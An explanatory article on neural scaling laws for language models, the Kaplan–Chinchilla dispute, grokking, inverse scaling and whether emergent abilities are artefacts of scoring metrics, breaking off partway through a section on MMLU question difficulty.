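# Sudden capability jumps, smooth scaling and grokking in large language models

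## How loss falls with parameters, data and compute

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by computing how likely each possible continuation of a passage is. Chatbots and coding agents build on these predictions. Developers have improved the models in large part by making them larger and training them on more text with more computing power. As model size, data and computing power increase, the average prediction error falls along a smooth curve that a short formula, the scaling law, describes well. Scores on particular tasks improve less regularly. Some stay at the level of guessing through several model sizes and then climb steeply. Researchers disagree about how many of these climbs reflect a sudden change inside the model and how many result from the scoring method. Small networks can also show a delay known as grokking, in which they fit their training examples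 quickly but get new examples right only much later.

### Tokens, parameters and training

A model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which made scaling laws widely known, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, with about 1.4 tokens per word. For any stretch of text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

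The model calculates the probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. These start out random, and nobody writes facts or grammar into them by hand, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its introduction. Most language models are transformers, which stack many layers of the same design. An embedding table at the bottom turns each token into a list of numbers, and an output layer at the top turns the final numbers into probabilities. The layers in between contain attention heads, each of which computes how much each earlier token should count at the current position and mixes in information from those tokens accordingly.

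At each step of training, the training program runs a batch of text through the model, compares the model's predicted probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes those tokens more likely. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. Kaplan and colleagues typically ran 250,000 steps with about half a million tokens in each batch. Developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, so that they can test a model at several points in its training. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting values of the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a different seed changes the final loss by about 0.02.

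Loss measures prediction error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. Researchers report a model's loss as the average over a large body of text.

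A network with a low loss on its training text may have memorised those passages, or it may have learned regularities that hold in other text too, which is called generalisation. To tell these apart, researchers measure the loss on a test set (also called a validation set) that they never train on. Kaplan and colleagues reserved 660 million of their roughly 23 billion tokens for this. When the training loss keeps falling while the test loss stalls or rises, the network is overfitting. Overfitting was a minor worry for Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, because their models trained on less than all of the available text. Every passage was new to the model, so the training loss served as an estimate of the test loss.

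Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters. Compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the form of scaling law that most later work uses:

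L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since no one can foresee every next word. A/N^a is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^b is the loss added because it is trained on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers obtain all five constants by fitting the formula to finished training runs.

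The constants in the original paper turned out to be faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from one of its charts and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded its results too coarsely. The corrected law is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

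For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, one billion to the power 0.3478 is about 1,350, so the size penalty is 482.01/1,350, or 0.357. The data penalty is 2085.43/5,863, or 0.356. Adding E gives a loss of 2.53. If parameters and data both grow tenfold, the size penalty falls by a factor of 10^0.3478, or 2.23, and the data penalty by a factor of 2.32. E does not change, so the loss falls to 2.13. The table also shows the result of one more tenfold increase. Its last column expresses the loss as a probability, the geometric average of what the model assigns to the correct token.

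| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 | 12% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.96 | 14% |

Each row uses a hundred times as much compute as the one above it. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40 and the next by only 0.18. Increasing only N or only D is less effective. With the data fixed at 20 billion tokens, a ten-billion-parameter model reaches a loss of 2.33, and no model of any size could get below 2.17. In the formula, a small increase in N or D always produces a small decrease in L, so it predicts no sudden drops. These figures are approximate, since the standard error on E alone is 0.03.

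The formula also has known weaknesses. It assumes that a model trains on each token only once, but *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that developers often repeat data. It also treats the two penalties as independent. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on two large grids of training runs and found errors of several per cent when a model was very large or very small for its amount of data. Adding one exponent that links the penalties cut the error on larger runs by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most of their tests. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) object that the formula lacks theoretical support and often fits worse than more flexible methods. These disputes concern errors of a few per cent in fitting a smooth surface. Researchers still debate why the surface is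 smooth.

### How two teams found the law and disagreed about it

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When neither data nor compute was a limit, loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent. The power-law trends held over eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in parameters and a little over two in data. At a fixed number of parameters, varying the ratio of width to depth fortyfold had only a slight effect on loss, as did changing the number of attention heads.

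Kaplan et al.'s formulas had no constant E, although they noted that the curves must flatten eventually. The omission makes their exponents look far smaller than later ones. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives a compute exponent of 0.057 for Kaplan's total loss and 0.178 for the part of Hoffmann's loss above E.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three methods, they fixed a compute budget, used it to train models of different sizes, and plotted the final loss against size. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones left too little compute for data. They repeated this for nine budgets and tracked how the best size changed.

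Both teams found smooth curves, but they disagreed about how to use more compute. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about 5.5 times larger and trained on only 1.8 times as much data under Kaplan's law, whereas under Hoffmann's law both would grow by a factor of a little over three. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also close to the optimum calculated from the corrected constants.

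Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same slow schedule for every model, so the loss partway through a run was higher than it would have been if the run had been planned to end there. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found that it accounted for little of the disagreement. They tracked the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Hoffmann's exponent is 0.5, while Kaplan's is 0.88, or 0.73 after correcting for batch size.

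Porian and colleagues first copied Kaplan's set-up and got an exponent of about 0.85. Counting the operations in the output layer, which Kaplan had left out, lowered it to 0.70. They then shortened the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero, because for small models it had lasted about as long as the ideal training run, or longer. This lowered the exponent to 0.60. Fitting the decline of the learning rate to each run lowered it only to 0.57. Finally, they tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one optimiser setting for each model size. Without any decline in the learning rate, this gave 0.50 on one dataset and 0.52 on another.

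Pearce and Song stress how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's count left out the embedding table, which is a trivial part of a large model but about half of one with 20 million parameters. When Pearce and Song restricted Hoffmann's formula to Kaplan's model sizes and left out the embeddings, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the counting less weight. With thorough tuning, they got a reasonable law from each of six ways of counting parameters, but when they tried only four or sixteen settings per model size, they could not recover a law at all. The accounts differ on which mistake mattered most, but all of them trace the problem to small models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed Hoffmann's original analysis in several ways and found that its advice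 held up.

### Four variables along which a jump may occur

A jump is a rise from near-chance to good performance over a small change in model size, the amount of training data, the number of steps within one run, or the date.

The term "emergent ability" came from comparing models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define it as an ability that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". CSET notes that this definition omits suddenness and unpredictability, though both are central to the paper's claims. In one of the paper's examples, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until the model reached 13 billion parameters, where the score rose sharply. Each point on such a plot is a separate, finished model, so the plot does not show whether the 13-billion-parameter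 model learned arithmetic gradually or abruptly during training. The order of the points can also depend on whether the axis measures parameters or compute, since Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used about the same compute.

Grokking is a jump over training steps, in which the network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all the division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. It answered nearly all the training problems correctly within a thousand steps, but took close to a million to do as well on the problems they had held back. Model size and data stayed constant, so a plot against either would have shown a single point.

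A sudden jump in accuracy over training steps can also appear as a jump over training set size. On a related task, Power and colleagues found that near the smallest workable training sets, removing 1 per cent of the data increased the time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. If a researcher stops every run after the same number of steps, only networks with enough data will have generalised by then. A plot of test accuracy against training set size will therefore show a sharp rise, whose position depends on when the researcher stopped the runs.

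Progress over calendar time reflects release schedules, training data, model design and prompting as well as scale. If a developer moves from the first row of the table above to the second between two releases, users see the whole difference at once, whereas intermediate models would have spread it out. A sharp threshold in model size may also look gradual over the years, because developers cross it at different dates and the threshold itself moves. For example, Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion had not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and changes in design as likely reasons. Scores can also rise without new training, as when users found that asking a model to reason step by step improved its mathematics.

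### Why average loss leaves single abilities open

The loss in a scaling law is an average over every token in a large body of text, and any one ability affects the predictions of very few of them. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum, and that a model goes from guessing those digits at random to getting them all right. Its loss on those tokens drops from 2.30 to zero, but the average drops by only 0.000023, which is nearly a thousand times smaller than the difference from training with a new random seed. The loss curve would therefore look the same whether the ability appeared overnight or over months of training.

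Two models with equal average loss may also differ in where their errors fall. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that as models grow, some tasks improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse. They built a program to forecast task scores and found that it was more accurate when it used the model's probabilities for individual tokens than when it used only the average loss, because averaging discards information about particular abilities.

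Loss still matters. Lourie and colleagues rely on other researchers' finding that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when their loss is the same. This fits with the results of Hu and colleagues, whose models were trained on many different datasets. But even when the link between loss and ability is fixed, a small drop in loss can bring a large gain in ability. If a task becomes possible only within a narrow band of loss, a model that improves smoothly will pass through the band quickly, and its score on that task will jump.

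A model's score on a task depends on how the task is scored as well as on the model's loss. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers for six tasks that showed emergence, and found that it was already improving in small models that still scored at chance. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes, just as steady overall economic growth hides the particular inventions behind it.

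## Benchmark scores across model sizes: smooth rises and jumps

The dispute over jumps began with plots that researchers published between 2020 and 2022. They gave the same test to a family of models, built by one developer to a common design in several sizes, and plotted each model's score against its parameter count or training compute. Most of these tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples before the question and the model receives no further training. Some scores rose steadily with size, others jumped, and a few fell.

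### Steady improvement, and how BIG-bench measured it

GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters set records on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and PIQA (questions about everyday physical situations). PaLM set records on three tests of arithmetic reasoning. Wei and colleagues point out that scores on these benchmarks rose smoothly with model size, so a model can set a record without a sudden jump in performance.

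BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks assembled by about 450 researchers, made it possible to compare score curves across many tasks. The BIG-bench paper defines two measures of a curve's shape. Both use the steps d, the changes in score from each model to the next larger one, and the overall improvement I, the highest score minus the lowest. I is made negative if the best score belongs to a smaller model than the worst.

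linearity = I / √(mean of d²)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of d²)

One large step raises the mean of the squared steps a lot but barely affects their median. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The total improvement is 85 points, in steps of 5, 10 and 70, which gives a linearity of 2.1 and a breakthroughness of 8.5. If the scores had risen from 5 to 90 in three equal steps, both measures would be 3.

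Breakthroughness is sensitive to noise on tasks where most models score at chance, because the median step is then mostly noise and halving the noise doubles the result. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* that the two measures did not sort tasks reliably, and they also checked the curves by eye.

Tasks that depend on knowledge or memorisation tended to improve gradually, according to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the BIG-bench contributors. Breakthroughs occurred on tasks with several steps or components, and on tasks with brittle scoring, where an answer with a small error gets no credit. Berti and colleagues list figure-of-speech detection, identifying chemical elements and a modified form of arithmetic as tasks with high breakthroughness.

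Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They classed 58 as improving smoothly and 67 as emergent, and found 45 on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, including five on which larger models did worse. Of the 67 emergent tasks, 42 stayed near chance until PaLM. Emergent tasks were most common in areas such as analogical reasoning, word meaning and social reasoning, and relatively uncommon in arithmetic and mathematics. Many multi-step tasks were still flat and may have needed a larger model. The sorting also involved judgement, because two of the researchers had to agree on what counted as "near-random". They classed the chemical elements task as improving smoothly.

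### The jumps

The table lists some of the best-known cases from Wei and colleagues. The last column compares the training compute of the model that first beat chance with that of the next smaller model in its family. It is calculated from their list of models.

| Test | First model above chance | Training compute (operations) | Compute relative to next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit arithmetic | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.9 times |
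| Three-digit arithmetic | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 5.2 times |
| MMLU | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 14 times |
| MMLU | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 43 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 5.6 × 10^23 | 66 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8.7 times |

The arithmetic test, from BIG-bench, combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Its threshold is the point where scores first rise above zero, which is well short of competence. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that on three-digit addition alone, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1 per cent of the time, the 13-billion model 8 per cent and the 175-billion model 80 per cent. Most of the rise took place between the two largest models.

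A model that guesses scores 25 per cent on MMLU. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed under 30 per cent, and the 280-billion-parameter model reached 60 per cent. The gain was largest in the humanities and social sciences and smallest in science and mathematics.

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When given one solved example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size. GPT-3's flat scores led its developers to suspect its design, which processes text only from left to right, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. The largest version of PaLM later beat chance with the same left-to-right design, so their diagnosis was wrong.

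Wei and colleagues also counted a technique as emergent if it helped only large models. In chain-of-thought prompting, the tester gives the model solved examples that show intermediate steps, and the model writes out its own steps before answering. This beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only from about 10^23 operations, the scale of LaMDA with 68 billion parameters. Further training on tasks phrased as instructions lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and began to help at about the same scale as chain-of-thought prompting. Training a model to write out its working for eight-digit addition had a far lower threshold, helping from 40 million parameters.

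### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared such jumps with the scaling laws. They argued that a large model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not, since any one task barely affects the average loss. They compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. The comparison explains how jumps can coexist with smooth loss, but not why a particular ability jumps, which they said was unclear.

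One of their examples shows a much milder jump than the arithmetic case. When a Google model doubled in size from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of its programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent. The previous hundredfold increase in size had produced only very small gains.

They also concluded that scaling laws make it less risky to pay for a larger model, since its loss will almost certainly be lower, but that the developer may not know which useful or harmful abilities it will have. This concern applies whenever tests on small models give too little warning, even if the jumps are not perfectly vertical.

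### Scores that fall with size

On some tasks, scores fell as models got larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks. It drew 99 submissions, and 11 won prizes after tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that spanned about five orders of magnitude in training compute. The organisers kept some of the models private so that entrants could not tailor tasks to them. Human workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98 per cent of the time, so the tasks were not simply mislabelled.

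McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

- Larger models rely more on memorised text, even against instructions. Asked to repeat a sentence containing a spelling mistake, they were more likely to correct it.
- Models imitate faults in their training data, such as common errors of logic.
- An easier task can distract from the real one. When the testers added "not" to ordinary questions, a model could still answer the original question.
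- Correct examples can mislead. In one task, every sample bet with good odds had also paid off, and the final bet had not.

Adding a larger model changed many of these trends. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the 11 tasks to PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. Performance kept falling on four tasks, rose throughout on one, and fell and then rose again on six. On several of those six, the largest model still scored no better than the smallest. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, medium-sized models do the distracting one, and large models can ignore it.

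A single solved example in the prompt turned the four remaining downward curves into flat or U-shaped ones, so the direction of a curve depends on the prompt as well as on model size. McKenzie and colleagues also saw the opposite reversal on a task about resisting instructions hidden in later text, where performance improved with size and then got worse. These cases are in one respect harder to forecast than jumps, because a clear trend across small models pointed in the wrong direction.

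### How much the early plots could show

The plots had few points, often far apart. Wei and colleagues list eight sizes of GPT-3 and thirteen of LaMDA, but only four each of Gopher and Chinchilla and three of PaLM. Gopher's MMLU score rises between a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 280 billion, which used 43 times as much compute. A steady rise across that gap would produce the same two points as a sudden jump anywhere within it.

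*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) makes this objection and tests it. When only five models span many orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth S-shaped curve can look like a break. When the researchers added more models, tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent followed smooth S-curves. Scores on such a curve can still rise fast enough to count as a jump, even though the curve has no discontinuity.

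Berti and colleagues describe a much larger analysis by Sun and Wang (2025), who examined two sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models from a public leaderboard. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition, and some curves were wavy or U-shaped. This is weaker evidence about any single model family, because models with different training data may cross a threshold at different sizes. Pooling them would then make sharp rises look gradual, even though Sun and Wang allowed for differences in architecture.

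The models in the early plots also differed in more than size. Between the two LaMDA models on either side of the arithmetic jump, Google increased the parameters 2.4 times and the training tokens 2.2 times, so the plot cannot show which mattered. OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on the same 300 billion tokens, but this left the larger models with less data per parameter. The 13-billion model had 23 tokens per parameter and the 175-billion model fewer than two, far below the ratio of 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended. With more data, a smaller model might have crossed the same threshold. Developers had also usually trained each size only once, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, so part of a jump could be due to the random seed.

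Wei and colleagues cautioned that the scale at which an ability appears can vary between models. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM that outperformed larger models on 14 tasks also used slightly less compute than the largest GPT-3 and about half as much as the largest LaMDA. The benefit of training on instructions was first seen at 68 billion parameters, but soon afterwards in an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. The thresholds in the table therefore describe particular models and are not minimum sizes for adding numbers or passing an exam.

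These objections concern where a jump lies, how steep it is and what caused it. A separate objection is that the scoring method creates many of the jumps. This objection applies even to a plot with plenty of well-matched models.

### The dispute over the word "emergence"

Wei and colleagues took the idea of emergence from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, "More Is Different", and compared the jumps to phase transitions, such as water freezing. Other researchers use "emergent" for any ability that developers did not explicitly train, whether or not it appeared suddenly.

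Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that a jump in a score is not emergence in the sense used in complexity science. In that field, a system has emergent properties if a few large-scale quantities are enough to predict its behaviour without the details of its parts, whether or not it changes suddenly. Replacing the details with such quantities is called coarse-graining. For example, engineers can predict how a fluid flows from quantities such as its pressure and total mass, without following each molecule.

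They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- Adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system passes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition, into an organisation that needs a new description.
- The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
- It finds a small set of basic elements from which it can build up the regularities in its data.
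- Abilities gained on one task carry over to different ones.

A benchmark curve reveals little about most of these. Krakauer and colleagues add that claims of emergence need stricter evidence for language models than for physical systems. A crystal's properties arise from many simple, nearly identical atoms, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts every weight individually to fit an enormous body of human writing. Training may therefore have in effect programmed a new skill into the model. They compare this to a computer program that may do nothing useful until a programmer adds its last control loop, a sudden improvement that nobody would call emergent. They also doubt the comparison with freezing, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" combines a huge number of interdependent weights and words.

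Krakauer and colleagues consider OthelloGPT a better candidate. Researchers trained this transformer only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed a representation of the board without any increase in scale. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious, because another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network used it to choose moves was weak.

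This objection does not affect the measured curves. Wei and colleagues stated their own definition of emergence, and Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that science has no single accepted definition. The disagreement matters when someone infers from a jump that the network has reorganised internally, as the comparison with phase transitions encourages. To test that inference, researchers need to find a mechanism inside the network and check that changing it changes the ability. According to Berti and colleagues, researchers have begun to do this for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested.

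## Whether the scoring method creates the jumps

Under exact-match scoring, a model that gets nine digits of a ten-digit answer right scores the same as one that writes nonsense. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump. They defined "emergent abilities" as changes with scale that are both sharp and unpredictable. The BIG-bench researchers had already noticed that loss on a task could improve smoothly while accuracy jumped. Schaeffer and colleagues turned this observation into a mathematical model and tested its predictions.

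### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

The model starts with a loss per token that falls as a power of the number of parameters N, where c and a are positive constants:

loss = (c/N)^a

There is no constant E, which suits arithmetic, because a sum has only one right answer. Since loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the probability p of the correct token is exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Suppose that an answer has L tokens (L no longer stands for loss here) and that errors in different tokens are independent. The whole answer is then right with probability of about p^L, and the average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

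| Probability of each correct token (p) | Loss per token | Exact match (p^10) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy, p, from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 11 points to exact match, while raising it half as much, from 0.8 to 0.95, adds 49. The number of wrong tokens is proportional to 1 − p, so it falls at a constant rate as p rises.

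A small test set makes the jump look sharper still. At p = 0.5, a model gets about one answer in a thousand fully right, so on a test of 100 questions it has a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero. Wide gaps between model sizes also make a climb look sharper.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent. Dependence can weaken the effect. If a model always got either every token right or every token wrong, exact match would equal p, however long the answer was.

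The formula also does not make every climb steep. It implies that the negative logarithm of exact match equals L times the loss on the answer tokens, so two scores are enough to calculate the factor by which that loss fell, whatever L is. GPT-3's rise from 8 to 80 per cent on three-digit addition, between 13 and 175 billion parameters, requires the loss to fall by a factor of 11. Over the same range, the size penalty in the corrected scaling law falls only by a factor of 2.5. If the formula holds, exact match exaggerated an improvement in addition that was already much faster than the improvement in predicting ordinary text.

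Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation because the answer is often a single letter, so L is 1. The usual score gives a point if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. If that probability rises from 0.26 to 0.30 while the closest rival's falls from 0.30 to 0.26, the score on that question flips from 0 to 1. The Brier score changes smoothly with the probabilities because it adds up the squared gaps between them and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower Brier scores are better. A weakness of this explanation is that accuracy on a whole test jumps only if many questions flip at about the same model size.

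### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3's arithmetic, using the four models available through OpenAI's public interface, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. They also scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. This distance shrank steadily with model size. As answers got longer, the distance grew roughly in proportion to their length and exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically, as the formula predicts.

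They also tested the models on more questions, still scoring by exact match. All four models scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the sums. This is good evidence that the smaller models had some ability. The evidence that ability improves smoothly with size is weaker, because there were only four sizes and the largest model was 26 times the size of the next. Token edit distance can also fall when a model merely learns how many digits an answer should have.

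For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published BIG-bench results. They applied the breakthroughness formula to all 39 of the benchmark's preferred scores and found possible jumps under at most five. In a list of jumps that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92 per cent appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. That share would be high anyway if most tasks used those two scores, so it does not show that the scores caused the jumps. BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, and the jumps did not appear under the other scores, which is stronger evidence. The jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy also disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same tasks with the Brier score.

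"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also suggests that some jumps may be due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and results from about ten model families. Multiplying these gives nearly 90,000 combinations, though the paper puts the total at about a million. With that many combinations, noise alone could produce a few apparent jumps.

The last test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" created jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any. When small networks were trained to compress and reconstruct photographs, their average error fell smoothly as network size increased, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily on single images, but appeared to jump when earning a point required getting several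 images right. These experiments show that a scoring method can create a jump without any sudden change in the network, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose this way.

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their conclusion. In their May 2023 preprint, they wrote that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's choice of metrics". In the final version, they replaced this with the statement that the choice of metric can explain the observations. They also said that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of those previously reported appear to be mirages.

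### Thresholds in loss

Wei and colleagues considered this explanation in 2022 and accepted that exact match could disguise gradual gains on long answers. But they called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occurred on classification tasks such as MMLU and Word in Context. They added that it doesn't explain why the intermediate steps in a model's working suddenly become better than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice accuracy also has a step, since a question gets full credit if the model ranks the correct option first and none otherwise. Settling the point required re-scoring the multiple-choice tests with a continuous score and checking whether small models were improving.

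In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted each checkpoint's scores on 12 tests against its training loss. The points from all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model did as well as a large one once it had reached the same loss. Another 28 models, with between 300 million and 6 billion parameters, followed the same pattern.

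On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the mathematical word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues suggest that scores on these four rose later because the tests are harder. RACE, a reading test, has a similar format to MMLU, but its questions are about a passage that the model is given, and scores on it improved from the start.

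Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. On a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has a Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores much better even though neither uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 therefore beats guessing, and the models did not reach that until they crossed the threshold.

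The same objection applies to the LaMDA result, for which Schaeffer and colleagues showed Brier scores on four tasks. Du and colleagues assume that these scores were divided by the number of options, and calculate that, on this assumption, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. If so, the smooth curves showed small models becoming less confident in their wrong answers, and the ability still appeared only at the largest size. The objection does not apply to the arithmetic and image experiments.

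Du and colleagues went on to redefine emergence. In their definition, an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher training loss and present in models with lower training loss. If η is the threshold, the score above chance is zero while the loss is higher than η, and increases as the loss falls below it. For a fixed amount of training data, the loss is E + (N0/N)^a, where N0 is another fitted constant. Setting this equal to η gives the smallest model that has the ability:

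N = N0/(η − E)^(1/a)

More data lowers the loss at any given size, so it also lowers this minimum. For example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because Meta had trained it on more and better-filtered text.

Du and colleagues describe scores that climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2, where earlier plots seemed to show a sudden jump. However, they graded GSM8K by exact match after several steps of working and did not re-score it with a continuous score, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation remains open for that test. The value of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer. Du and colleagues could not look for the same thresholds in other model families, because the largest model in Pythia, a family of open models, never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints.

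### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat average score can hide gains on some questions and losses on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Their continuous score depends only on the correct option's share of the probability a model gives to all the listed options, not on how the model divides the rest among the wrong ones. They sorted the questions into ten groups by how well models below the threshold did on them.

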